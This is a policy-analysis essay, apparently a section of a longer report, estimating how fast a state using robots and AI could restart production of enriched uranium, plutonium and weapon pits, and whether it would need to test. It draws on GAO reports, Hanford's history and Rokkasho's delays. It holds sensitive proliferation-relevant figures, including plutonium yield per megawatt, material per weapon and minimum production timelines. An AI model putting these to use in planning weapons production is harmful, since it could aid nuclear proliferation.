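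Automation could take over construction more directly than any other step. The Chinese buildings took 12 to 18 months to build, and each holds several times the capacity needed for a hundred weapons a year. Binder's figure of three to six months for an ordinary factory looks plausible for a smaller hall if the machines to fill it are ready.

It is harder to judge how fast centrifuges could be made. A factory can produce them while robots put up the building, but very few organisations know how to make good centrifuges. Urenco and Orano both rely on technology from one jointly owned company, and the World Nuclear Association notes that the countries hosting Urenco's plants have no access to that technology. Germany could therefore find it easier to take over the centrifuges at Urenco's Gronau plant than to build more. Centrus, which has a working design, began making centrifuges for its expansion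 in December 2025 and expects the first new capacity in 2029. Some of that time must go on setting up suppliers, which automated industry could speed up. A state without a design would also have to develop one and test which versions last, and extra robots would help less with that.

Start-up time is the other uncertainty. The two Chinese plants that opened in 2023 began operating roughly eight and fourteen months after construction ended. Some of that time was probably spent fitting and connecting machines, which robots could do around the clock. Testing has to come afterwards, and a fault found late can force the builders to redo earlier work. Small shortages can also hold back a finished plant. In 2024 Centrus fell short of its planned output because the Department of Energy was late in supplying storage cylinders. Every enrichment plant also needs a separate conversion plant to turn mined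 uranium into the gas it enriches, so a state starting from nothing has to build both.

Together, these figures give a rough minimum time. A state that already makes centrifuges would need 11 to 14 months, with three to six months of building followed by eight months of start-up at the faster Chinese pace. If robots also installed the machines quickly, leaving only a few weeks of testing, the total could fall to between four and seven months. Nobody has attempted either schedule. There is no good basis for estimating the time for a state that must first develop a centrifuge, and development could easily take longer than everything else. Running time adds little, since a working plant with a capacity of half a million SWU a year can do the enrichment for one weapon in under four days.

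This is much shorter than the 130 weeks that Harney and colleagues' schedule implies for HEU production in a poor and secretive state. It is also within or close to Holdren's range of a month to a year for making the weapon afterwards. Enrichment would therefore no longer be an obvious candidate for the slow step in an automated industry with a tested centrifuge design.

Laser enrichment, which uses light to pick out U-235, is the main candidate for a method that might reduce the minimum time further. Its developers expect it to be cheaper and more flexible than centrifuges, though it would still have to supply the same 5,000 SWU per weapon. Global Laser Enrichment, owned by Silex and Cameco, plans a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, but has not announced its capacity. The company obtained a licence for an earlier project in Wilmington, North Carolina, yet SIPRI's list of significant plants contains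 no laser plant. AI might well speed up the remaining research, but a state in a hurry would still take a considerable risk by choosing lasers over a centrifuge it knew how to build.

All of these times apply only if nobody attacks the plant. Iran spent decades building its enrichment industry and lost the use of its three known working plants in a 12-day war. Robots could rebuild faster than Iran has, but an enemy could bomb the new plant before it began operating. Even four months of construction would give that enemy time to decide whether to attack.

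## How fast plutonium could be produced

A state without a good centrifuge design could make plutonium instead. It would have to build a reactor, run it until enough plutonium had formed in the fuel, let the fuel cool, and then separate the plutonium in a heavily shielded plant. (A state that still had a stock of separated plutonium could skip all of this.)

The first batch of plutonium requires these steps in that order, so its minimum production time is harder to shorten than that of HEU. An enrichment plant can start producing when it is half built, but a reactor can't, and a separation plant can't start work until the first fuel has been removed from the reactor and cooled.

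Only the construction of the separation plant can overlap with the other steps. Suppose the reactor takes *B* months to build, *R* months to make one weapon's worth of plutonium, and the fuel takes *K* months to cool. The separation plant takes *A* months to build and *S* months to treat the first batch. The material is then ready after

max(*B* + *R* + *K*, *A*) + *S* months.

### Plutonium from reactor heat

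Splitting a uranium atom releases heat and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to split another atom to keep the chain reaction going, and others escape or are absorbed by the reactor's structure. In a reactor that runs on natural uranium, this leaves roughly one neutron per split atom to be absorbed by uranium-238, which then turns into plutonium. A reactor's heat output is therefore a good guide to how much plutonium it makes.

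The blogger Milan, in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*, quotes a rule of thumb from a 2002 book by the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak. In a natural-uranium reactor, each megawatt (MW) of heat goes with about one gram of plutonium a day. Over a year that makes

plutonium in kg = 0.365 × heat output in MW × share of the year at full power.

Garwin and Charpak say that the first reactor at Hanford, the wartime plutonium site in Washington state, ran at 250 MW and made about 100 kg of plutonium a year. The formula gives 91 kg even if the reactor never stops, so it is only accurate to within about 10%.

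A state that wanted 260 warheads, Britain's declared ceiling, would need 1,040 kg of plutonium at 4 kg per warhead. The table assumes that the state's reactors run for 83.7% of the year, the average for power reactors in the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

| Total heat output | Plutonium per year | Significant quantities per year | Running time for 260 warheads |
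| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 MW | 76 kg | 10 | 13.6 years |
| 1,000 MW | 306 kg | 38 | 3.4 years |
| 10,000 MW | 3,055 kg | 382 | 4 months |

The heat output in the last row is about that of three large power stations, so many industrial countries could reach it. Even the 1,000 MW reactor makes a significant quantity in under ten days. Running time therefore seriously limits the size of the arsenal but hardly affects the date of the first weapon.

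The rule overestimates how much plutonium ordinary power stations produce. They use enriched fuel and keep it in the reactor for years, so they burn much of the plutonium they make. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho should eventually extract 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year from 400 tonnes of used fuel, according to IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). That is 8 kg, or one significant quantity, per tonne of fuel. At that rate, the 20 tonnes of fuel a large power reactor uses in a year would contain about 160 kg of plutonium when removed, less than a fifth of the amount the rule gives for the reactor's heat output.

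That is still 20 significant quantities a year, and used fuel accumulates. A country that had run ten large reactors for thirty years would have about 6,000 tonnes of it, containing some 48 tonnes of plutonium. Most of the fuel would have cooled long ago. For such a country *B*, *R* and *K* are zero, and it would have to build only the separation plant. The plutonium would be reactor-grade, which might not suit the country's old warhead designs.

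### The wartime record at Hanford

Hanford is the best evidence of how fast a state can go from an empty site to producing plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) gives most of the dates for Hanford's first reactor.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 1943 | Construction begins |
| 13 September 1944 | Workers load the fuel |
| 26 September 1944 | The chain reaction starts |
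| February 1945 | The first plutonium leaves for Los Alamos |
| 16 July 1945 | The first nuclear test uses Hanford plutonium |

Hanford's first plutonium delivery came about 16 months after construction began. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June 1943 as the start of construction, which would make the interval 20 months. The two figures may count from different stages of the work on the site.

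Hanford made its first delivery of plutonium four to five months after the chain reaction started. In that time it had to run the reactor, cool the fuel and separate the plutonium. The reactor reached full power only in February 1945, the month of the first delivery, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. Reaching full power sooner could presumably have shortened the interval but not eliminated it.

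A former nuclear power rearming today would know that its reactor worked and might have the drawings, whereas Hanford's builders had almost nothing to copy. ASCE describes the research behind Hanford's design as slender and mostly about a year old. But the Manhattan Project could draw on a huge wartime economy and take risks that few governments would now accept, and its successors are still cleaning up the waste. Automated industry could do the work of the wartime workforce, but the government would still have to be willing to take the risks.

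A state that has kept an old reactor can save most of the construction time. The United States shut down the B Reactor at the end of 1946, restarted it in 1948 and ran it for most of the next twenty years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* says that making weapon-grade plutonium in China's old production reactor at Guangyuan would likely involve significant difficulties, but fewer than building a new reactor.

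### Why modern plants take longer

Reactors now take far longer to build than Hanford's did. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives an average of 9.4 years for 2013 to 2022, and the campaign group WISE (2025) gives 9.6 years for the seven reactors that started up in 2024. Construction times varied widely among the three reactors that joined the grid in 2025. The World Nuclear Association reports that Zhangzhou 2 in China took about 5.2 years and Rajasthan 7 in India about 13.6 years.

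Many of the causes of slow reactor construction are institutional. Visualizing Energy lists longer licensing, stricter safety rules and public opposition, including a protest by some 200,000 people against the Lemoniz plant near Bilbao in 1977. Builders also suspended work for a time on most of the reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years. The World Nuclear Association names only one exception, an Indian prototype.

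An analyst quoted in *Energy Market Analysis*, from the trade magazine ENR, goes further and calls the delays "bureaucratic and managerial". His best evidence is that some countries have avoided them. China has built 51 reactors since 1990 in a median of under six years, while Europe's median after the Chernobyl accident reached 13 years. France once built quickly by repeating a standard design. South Korea also long took under six years, but its three newest reactors took more than eight, so even an experienced country can slow down.

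Still, "bureaucratic and managerial" causes don't explain why the quickest recent builder needed five years. Visualizing Energy also gives a physical cause, which is that reactors have become larger and more complex. A weapons programme could skip much of the added work. A power reactor needs turbines and is meant to last for decades, while the B Reactor generated no electricity. Five years is therefore a reasonable estimate for human builders to complete a good power station, but a plutonium reactor could be built faster.

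Some American companies have recently built small reactors much faster. In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a programme that let them use the department's own authorisation process, aiming to have at least three running by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline. The last was a test reactor in Idaho that Aalo Atomics took from groundbreaking to a chain reaction in less than eight months, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026).

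However, the US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026) describes this as a zero-power demonstration. A zero-power reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat, and so almost no plutonium. Aalo plans a reactor that will generate 10 MW of electricity in 2027. The eight months are good evidence that institutions can move quickly when a government wants them to, but weaker evidence of how long it takes to build a reactor that can run at high power for months.

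A separation plant is the slowest project to complete. Japan began building its Rokkasho plant in 1993 and expected to finish in 1997, but has since postponed completion 27 times. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) can be used to divide the delay into two parts.

Until 2011, most of the delays at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant had technical causes. Test operations began in 2006, but problems with a furnace that turns radioactive waste into glass stopped them for about three and a half years. Japan tightened its safety standards after the earthquake and Fukushima accident of March 2011, and the regulator's review became the main cause of delay. The regulator finished reviewing the basic design in 2020 and was still examining the details in 2026. IPFM's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes the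 27th postponement largely to a review of how the ground under the plant would move in an earthquake. The regulator worried that the project was "schedule-driven".

A rearming government could overrule its regulator, store the waste and leave vitrification for later. The danger would remain, because if an earthquake wrecked the plant, the state would lose its plutonium supply and contaminate its own territory. Still, Hanford must have had a working separation plant by early 1945, less than two years after construction began, so most of Rokkasho's 33 years cannot be a physical requirement.

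Output also takes time to build up. Rokkasho's operator plans to extract 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of the 2027 financial year and to reach the full 3.2 tonnes a year only in 2030. That is a slow start for a commercial plant, but the first 0.6 tonnes would give a weapons programme 75 significant quantities.

### Robots in places people cannot enter

The inside of a separation plant is too radioactive for people, so operators work from behind thick walls with remote equipment. A blocked pipe or broken part can stop the plant for a long time because nobody can go in and replace it. Capable robots could help more here than in an ordinary factory. They could inspect the damage at once and work on it around the clock. Radiation damages electronics, and a contaminated robot may never come out, but an automated industry would have plenty of replacements.

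AI could also do much of the explaining that regulators require. Rokkasho's operator had about 700 items to go through with the regulator, and 26 were still unfinished at the end of April 2026. The company's president blamed part of the delay on a gap between what the company thought it had to explain and what the regulator wanted to know. An AI system that could answer follow-up questions within minutes would probably have closed that gap much sooner.

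Tests are harder to shorten. Zhang notes that every Chinese power reactor must run at full power for 168 hours before it enters stable commercial operation, and using robots would not reduce that time. A government could order a shorter test, but it would then know less about whether the reactor was reliable.

The supply of neutrons also limits production. Better maintenance could keep reactors running for more of the year, but going from the current average of 83.7% to 100% would add only about a fifth to the plutonium they make. Any larger increase needs more reactor power. A state that has run out of tritium also has to divide its neutrons between making tritium and making plutonium.

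Radioactive decay is the firmest limit, because more robots would not speed it up. Uranium-238 that has absorbed a neutron first turns into neptunium. Half of the remaining neptunium decays into plutonium about every 2.4 days, so nearly all of it has changed after about three weeks. Used fuel also contains other radioactive substances, which make it hot and extremely dangerous at first. Cooling means waiting for the short-lived ones to decay. Robots might tolerate more radiation than a plant with human staff could allow, so a state might not wait as long as a power company would.

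### Fusion plants as a possible source

Fusion power plants, which would get their energy by joining light atoms, could one day also supply the neutrons needed to make plutonium. They would not need uranium in normal operation, so using one this way would be deliberate misuse.

Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, simulated plutonium production in a compact fusion plant with a constant fusion power of 500 MW. In the cases they examined, the plant could produce a significant quantity in less than six months at full power. They also summarise earlier work, which had varying results. A 2010 study of a hybrid fusion-fission machine found that it could take under 43 days. Glaser and Goldston concluded in 2012 that a fusion plant would produce plutonium about as fast as a fast breeder reactor, a fission reactor suited to making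 plutonium, of similar power. Franceschini and colleagues thought in 2013 that fusion plants could be faster than fission reactors.

For a state in a hurry, none of these times is much better than what a fission reactor can do. By Garwin and Charpak's rule, a fission reactor producing 500 MW of heat makes 8 kg of plutonium in 16 days. The advantage of fusion would be that an automated economy might already have built the plants for electricity.

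In *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), Hua, Desai and colleagues argue that anyone misusing a fusion plant would first have to make significant changes to it. Two of them worked for the fusion company Helion, which has an interest in avoiding the rules that apply to fission reactors. Their point still matters for the schedule, because the six-month figure from Ball and colleagues covers only operation at full power. A state would also need time to change the plant and separate the plutonium, and nobody has tried either at a commercial fusion plant.

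### What more reactors would shorten

Suppose a state takes a year to build a 1,000 MW reactor and needs three months in total for cooling and separation. Both figures are illustrative, though Hanford makes them plausible. The table compares one such reactor with ten built at the same time, assuming the separation plants are ready and have enough capacity.

| Plutonium for | One reactor | Ten reactors |
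| --- | --- | --- |
| One weapon (8 kg) | 15.3 months | 15.0 months |
| A hundred weapons (800 kg) | 46 months | 18 months |

Nine extra reactors bring the first weapon's material forward by about nine days and the hundredth's by more than two years. They shorten only *R*, the running time. Extra separation plants similarly let the state treat more fuel at once, but the first batch still has to cool and pass through every stage. Sharing production among reactors also gives the separation plants much more fuel to process. If ten reactors make 8 kg between them in a day, the plutonium is spread thinly through ten loads of fuel.

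Small reactors from an assembly line would make plutonium production a little more like enrichment, because the first ones could start while the factory was still making the rest. Aalo is moving into a million-square-foot factory to build reactors this way. A unit with 10 MW of electrical output would produce perhaps 30 MW of heat. By the rule for natural uranium, one unit would need about nine months to make 8 kg, and twenty would need about two weeks. The actual times would be longer, because the rule overestimates how much plutonium the unit's enriched fuel would yield. The state would gain most if the small reactors were also quicker to build, since *B* is the largest part of the wait in the example.

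Binder thinks robots could build a factory in three to six months. If they could build a reactor as fast, and the later steps took four to five months as they did at Hanford, the first plutonium would be ready in seven to eleven months. This estimate is optimistic about construction and perhaps too cautious about the later steps. It is longer than the four to seven months in the fastest enrichment schedule, which assumed that the state already had a tested centrifuge.

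A state with such a centrifuge would therefore probably choose uranium for its first weapon. It would need plutonium if it trusted only designs with plutonium pits, and a state with large stocks of cooled used fuel might find plutonium quicker. The decay and processing times that robots cannot remove add weeks or months to rearmament. Delays of many years, like those at Rokkasho, depend far more on how the state builds and regulates its plants.

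## How fast plutonium pits could be manufactured

Fissile material can't always be the slow step in rearmament, because the United States has far more plutonium than it needs for new pits but has had great trouble making the pits. Its 38.4 tonnes of military plutonium would be enough for 9,600 pits at 4 kg each, or 120 years of production at the planned rate of 80 a year. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that makes pits, produced only one pit certified for use in a weapon between October 2023 and October 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

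It is unclear whether making pits is inherently slow or whether the United States has been slow because it is at peace and has thousands of old pits in storage. A rearming state could avoid delays caused by those circumstances, but not delays inherent in the manufacturing.

### From a thousand pits a year to one

During the Cold War, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver could make more than 1,000 pits a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The FBI raided the plant in 1989 over safety and environmental violations, and pit production there never resumed.

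In 1996 the Department of Energy decided to make pits on a small scale at Los Alamos, in a building called Plutonium Facility 4 (PF-4). The laboratory had made the first pits in 1945 and a few more for research since then, yet it took until 2007 to produce one certified for use. By 2011 it had replaced the pits in 31 submarine warheads. It could make up to ten a year, but stopped in 2012 because the government needed no more.

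Congress then asked for much higher output. The table shows how the date for making 80 pits a year has moved.

| When | Source of the date | 80 pits a year by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence act for 2015 | Congress | 2027 |
| Later amendment | Congress | 2030 |
| March 2021 | Independent project review | 2036 |
| June 2021 | Acting head of the NNSA | 2032 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | GAO, from NNSA plans | 2036 |
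| April 2026 | Energy secretary's goal | 2030 |

The law also set interim targets of 10 pits in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Los Alamos made at most one of the 10 pits due in 2024.

The NNSA plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) gives September 2035 as the completion date for the Savannah River plant, with production from 2036, and officials told GAO that even this schedule might slip. In 2021 the NNSA expected the plant to cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. By early 2026 the estimate was over $22 billion, and in October the agency set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

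The Savannah River plant would cost $470 million for each pit it could make in a year. The capacity to enrich uranium for one weapon a year would cost about $3.4 million, based on the cost of Orano's planned enrichment plant. The comparison is unfair to Savannah River because its budget includes laboratories, security and waste handling, and because Orano's plant benefits from being very large. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold makes it hard to argue that material is always the expensive part.

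### The attempt to speed up Los Alamos

In a February 2026 memo, David Beck, who runs the NNSA's weapons programmes, set much higher targets. The Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog, obtained and published the memo. Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that Beck wants Los Alamos to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 and to be able to increase that to 100.

Two months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production. Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, reports that Wright's goals are 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030. Since Savannah River won't be ready by then, Los Alamos would have to make all 80.

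In August the NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, gave December 2028 as the target date for the 100 pits. He said production was moving "sooner and at significantly higher rates than previously believed possible", but did not disclose the current rate, how many pits had been finished or which reforms were responsible, according to *Williams* (Salem, 2026). It is unclear whether the output figures are formally classified, but outsiders can't check the claim without them. The government has also refused to release a study of pit production at the two sites, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico is suing for it, according to *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026).

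If Los Alamos had finished very few pits by August 2026, it would have to average about 43 a year to reach 100 on time. Greg Mello, who directs the Los Alamos Study Group, told The Washington Times in 2025 that the lab would not reach even 30 a year until 2030 or 2031. Meeting the target would suggest that much of the earlier delay came from a lack of urgency. If the lab misses it despite having money, political support and plenty of plutonium, that would suggest pits are hard to make quickly.

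### Where the time went

GAO's two reports describe many causes of delay, and the table gives an example of each. All the examples come from GAO except the lawsuit, which Liang (2026) describes in *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*.

| Cause | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Crowded old building | New fire alarms for the plutonium area at Los Alamos are 17 months late, mainly because other projects need the same space |
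| Glovebox supply | Bids for Savannah River were about 40% above plan, and few suppliers are qualified |
| Too few trained staff | Savannah River had difficulty hiring design engineers, and Los Alamos was short of electricians |
| Safety | Safety problems contributed to a shutdown of production work in PF-4 for two and a half years |
| Quality acceptance | Staff analyse the plutonium and the pit repeatedly, and a pit typically takes three months |
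| Lawsuits | In 2024 a judge ruled that the NNSA had not properly studied the environmental effects |
| Changing priorities | A project to install plutonium analysis equipment was on hold from 2016 to 2022 |

(A glovebox is a sealed compartment with gloves built into the wall, so that people can handle plutonium without touching or breathing it.)

The Savannah River plant will rely on 33 technologies that the NNSA calls critical, and by August 2022 outside reviewers had rated all of them mature enough for the project to go ahead. Since then, problems with plant design, purchasing and management have delayed the project, rather than any need for a scientific breakthrough.

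GAO's findings don't show which delay matters most, and adding the delays up would exaggerate the total because several overlap. To find the critical path, the NNSA would need a single schedule covering all the work at both sites. GAO recommended one in 2020, but the NNSA still didn't have one in September 2025. AI could probably build such a schedule quickly and keep it current if contractors supplied accurate data. At another NNSA project, GAO found that the contractor had replanned so often that the changes hid poor performance.

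### What a government in a hurry could skip

Lawsuits are the easiest source of delay to discount. The independent review gave 2036 as the date for full production three and a half years before the judge's ruling, so the ruling can't have caused that delay. Construction at Savannah River continued while the NNSA carried out the environmental study. A government facing a serious threat could also suspend the relevant law.

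Changing priorities explain much more of the delay. Between 2002 and 2014, officials proposed four other plutonium projects, including two larger production plants, and completed none of them. From 2005 to 2020, the NNSA received an average of $226 million a year for pit activities, less than a third of what it received for guarding its sites in 2021. The government could wait because it already had thousands of usable pits. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that it still can. They say the evidence on ageing doesn't justify making 80 pits a year, let alone the 205 now proposed in some plans.

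A state without any pits would have a much stronger reason to hurry. The best evidence of how fast it could make them is from 1945, when the first nuclear test came about five months after Hanford's first plutonium delivery. People who had never made a pit for a weapon therefore took at most that long to make one. They had prepared beforehand, needed only a few pits, and accepted dangers that a modern laboratory would not. Even so, the 11 years Los Alamos took from 1996 to 2007 were not a physical minimum.

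However, in March 2022 the head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, told Congress that no amount of money would allow the NNSA to reach 80 pits a year by 2030. The deadline was almost eight years away, twice as long as the whole Manhattan Project. The assessment was probably right for the agency with its existing rules and workforce. It doesn't imply that a government would need at least eight years if it could change the rules and had an almost unlimited supply of robot workers.

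A state that wanted its first pits quickly could also do without spare equipment. In 2024 the NNSA divided the main equipment for Los Alamos into two groups. It will first install 50 items that it considers critical for making 30 pits a year, and later another 113 that make production more reliable. A state could stop after the first group, but one broken machine could then stop the whole line.

Safety precautions are harder to skip, because an accident can cause a longer delay than they do. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and too much of it in one place can start an accidental chain reaction. Rocky Flats had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. Horwath reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (2026) that a glovebox fire there in June 2026 was the fourth preventable one since 2023, and that most of the site's gloveboxes lack the automatic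 fire suppression that the rules require.

Suppose ignoring some precautions saves six months but adds a 10% risk of an accident that closes the plant for two and a half years. The expected loss is three months, so a desperate government might accept the risk. At 20%, the expected loss would equal the six months saved. The true risk is unknown, and a state with two separate plants could take more risk than a state with one.

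Some rules may slow production without preventing many accidents. Liang reports that Beck told senators in April 2026 that the forecast for that year's output had risen after he consulted experts and changed the "regulatory environment" at Los Alamos. If the forecast is right, changing the rules will have increased output within months, in the same building and with much the same staff. Spaulding and Asplund, however, think the speed-up cuts corners on safety.

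### What robots could take over

Public evidence of automation in pit production is thin. In October 2026, EcoPortal's *Los Álamos prueba un robot para detectar contaminación radiactiva* (2026) reported that the laboratory was testing a robot to detect radioactive contamination so that workers would not be exposed. That could make routine checks faster and safer, but it is a long way from a robot that makes pits. Some production steps already use computer-assisted machines. Neither Beck nor Williams publicly credited robots or AI with the higher output expected at Los Alamos, so there is no measured speed-up to extrapolate from. (Some of the work may be secret.)

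The case for automation therefore depends on what now takes up time. At Savannah River, much of that time has gone into designing the plant. The NNSA chose the project in June 2021, and in April 2026 it did not expect to finish the design until the end of September. Contractors delivered drawings late, and one package of documents was too incomplete for the government to estimate the cost. Official review of a finished design and its budget can take another year. AI might save years on designing the plant, though it would add little to a weapon design that has already been tested.

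Automated industry should also be good at supplying gloveboxes. Savannah River needs contracts for 320 of them, and supply has been difficult because few human manufacturers are qualified and several projects compete for their time. Robots could work in simpler boxes, without gloves or windows, but the boxes would still have to be sealed and filled with a gas that keeps plutonium from burning.

Robots would make some buildings unnecessary. Los Alamos is spending $209 million on a new entrance for 800 extra employees who will work in its restricted area. Savannah River is planning a training centre with copies of the production equipment. The centre's estimated cost rose from $370 million to more than $2 billion before the NNSA relaxed some requirements. An automated plant would need somewhere for the first robots to practise, but it would not need a place to train each new worker.

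The old building at Los Alamos, PF-4, is a harder problem. It is the country's only plutonium facility that can do the full range of work, and pit production shares it with research and with making heat sources for space probes. Before installing new equipment, crews have to remove contaminated machinery from rooms that are still in use. Robots could do this around the clock without limits on radiation dose, but they would get in each other's way just as people do. A state with automated construction would probably do better to put up a new building, which it might finish before it could have cleared the old one.

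### The first pit and the thousandth

GAO says plutonium typically takes three months to go through pit production, from dismantling an old pit to inspecting the new one. This limits how soon a plant can finish its first pit, but not how many it can make per year, because many pits can be at different stages at once. Savannah River is planned to make more pits than Los Alamos mainly because it would have more equipment at some stages.

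Each pit takes a quarter of a year to make, so the number in progress is a quarter of the yearly output. The table assumes that this time is the same at every production rate, and it measures time from when the plant reaches full output. The last column uses Britain's declared ceiling of 260 warheads.

| Pits per year | Example | In progress at once | Time for 100 | Time for 260 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
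| 10 | Los Alamos, 2007 to 2012 | 2 or 3 | 10 years | 26 years |
| 30 | Los Alamos, original goal | 7 or 8 | 3.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 80 | Both sites, legal requirement | 20 | 15 months | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | Rocky Flats | 250 | 5 weeks | 3 months |

More robots, machines and floor space could move a state down this table, but they would do less to speed up the first pit. Three months is not a strict minimum, since some of that time may be spent waiting for a machine or a laboratory result, and robots could work through the night. The IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning metal into finished components suggests that a well-prepared workshop could be much faster. However, that estimate assumes clean metal, while Los Alamos starts with old pits and has to purify the plutonium.

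When people do the work, making the first pit quickly can delay mass production. Los Alamos put its resources into finishing the first certified pit for the W87-1, a new missile warhead, by late 2024. GAO lists this among the reasons the laboratory fell behind in installing equipment to make 30 pits a year. A state with enough robots could do both jobs at once, as long as the jobs didn't need the same rooms.

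Learning by trial and error could take longer than three months; four attempts in a row would take a year, though inspectors would catch many faults before a pit was finished. The number of attempts would depend heavily on whether the state had kept good records and how closely the new pits had to match the old ones.

Quality standards are partly a choice. The NNSA has to certify that each pit meets design and military requirements. A less demanding government could accept a wider range of results and skip some inspections, but it would have less reason to trust the weapon. AI could analyse measurements faster, but this wouldn't show whether an unusual pit will work unless someone knows how much the difference matters.

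Suppose robots take six months to build a pit plant, the slow end of Binder's range for an ordinary factory, and three months to equip it and rehearse. The first pit then takes the usual three months, so a state with plutonium in storage would have its first pit after a year. A state that had to make its plutonium would need 7 to 11 months to do so on the fast schedule, but it could build the pit plant at the same time and have its first pit after 12 to 14 months.

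Owning the plutonium would save at most two months in this example. If equipping the plant and rehearsing took a year instead of three months, owning the plutonium would save no time, because both states would be waiting for the pit plant. These durations are guesses, and nobody has built a pit plant nearly that quickly in recent decades. But the example shows why the American plutonium stock has done so little to speed up the country's pit programme.

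For later weapons, the supply of plutonium can become the limit again. A 1,000 MW plutonium reactor makes about 306 kg a year, enough for 76 pits at 4 kg each, so one reactor could nearly supply a plant that makes 80 pits a year. A plant as productive as Rocky Flats would use four tonnes a year and need 13 of these reactors. A state with a small stock of plutonium could therefore be limited at first by how fast it can make pits and later by how fast its reactors can make plutonium.

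### Uranium cores

A state that makes weapons with highly enriched uranium alone doesn't need plutonium pits. Uranium is also much less radioactive than plutonium, so workshops that handle it need less protection. This strengthens the case for beginning with uranium, at least for a state that has a good centrifuge and a uranium weapon design it trusts.

Uranium parts still need a factory, and new uranium factories have also been slow to build. The NNSA is building the Uranium Processing Facility at its Y-12 site in Tennessee to replace an ageing building. The project is six years late, and its main building will cost about $7.45 billion instead of the planned $4.73 billion. GAO attributes the overrun largely to the contractor's poor forecasting and to subcontracts without incentives for on-time delivery. Better management could have avoided much of the overrun, with or without AI.

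In September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that existing production lines at Y-12 had finished a set of sealed components for the B61-13 bomb seven months early. Y-12 also supplies enriched uranium for the navy's reactors. A state that gave up its warheads but kept making submarine fuel could retain some of the same skills and equipment, which might save it more time when rearming than a large plutonium stockpile without a workshop.

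## Whether rebuilt weapons would need explosive tests

A state that has finished its first new weapon can test it in an underground explosion or put it into service untested. Crews can prepare the test site while other workers are still making the fissile material and the cores, so a test may add little delay.

Suppose the first weapon takes *N* months to build, the site takes *P* months to prepare, and studying the result and correcting any faults takes *A* months. A state that insists on one test can then rely on its design after

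max(*N*, *P*) + *A* months.

In the fast schedule for plutonium weapons, the first pit was ready after 12 to 14 months. If preparing the test site took six months, the site would be ready before the weapon, and the test would add only *A*. If it took three years, the finished weapon would have to wait about two years. The test also destroys the weapon, so the state needs material for a second one before it has any arsenal.

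### Remaking a design the state has already tested

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, but it has kept replacing parts of its warheads and returning them to service. The work most like rearmament was at Los Alamos, which put new pits into 31 W88 submarine warheads by 2011. Los Alamos made the pits in a different plant from the originals and accepted them without an explosive nuclear test. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026) told a House subcommittee that the NNSA had built the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, almost a year early, and had finished an upgrade of the W88 that December.

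So a state can remake a tested design, or parts of one, without testing it again. The American record is weaker evidence on whether it could do so after a long break, because the United States never closed its laboratories, and people who had taken part in explosive tests trained many of the people who now certify its warheads. A state that disarmed forty years ago might have complete records but nobody who had ever compared a prediction with the result of an explosive test. Some of the original materials would also be unavailable, and the state would have to judge whether the substitutes affected how the weapon worked.

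A state that copies an old weapon exactly depends mainly on the tests of that weapon, so the size of its test archive matters less than it might seem. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese. (The usual American total of 1,054 includes 24 joint tests with Britain.) If China had to remake one of its own tested designs, its 45 tests might serve it nearly as well as a thousand would.

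### A simple first weapon

The United States tested its plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later it dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one before. The designers considered the uranium bomb simple enough to trust, and a test would have used up nearly all their highly enriched uranium.

Several states have since relied on weapons that they had not tested, or are thought to have done so.

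| Weapon | First available, by most accounts | Full-scale tests before then | Later history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US uranium bomb | 1945 | None | Worked at Hiroshima |
| US plutonium bomb | 1945 | One | Worked at Nagasaki |
| Israel | Late 1960s | None known | No confirmed test |
| South Africa | Around 1980 | None | Dismantled its six weapons around 1990 |
| Pakistan | By about 1990 | None | Tested in 1998 |

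(Some analysts attribute a flash that an American satellite detected in 1979 to an Israeli test, but nobody has confirmed it.)

Israel and South Africa are evidence that leaders will accept an untested weapon, but they don't show whether the weapon would have worked, for which first tests are better evidence. Eight states have openly tested nuclear explosives, and seven got a substantial explosion at the first attempt. The exception was North Korea, whose first test, in 2006, was far weaker than expected. All eight used human designers, and several had only primitive computers. A carefully prepared first weapon will therefore probably work, although eight attempts are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and a rushed programme might do worse.

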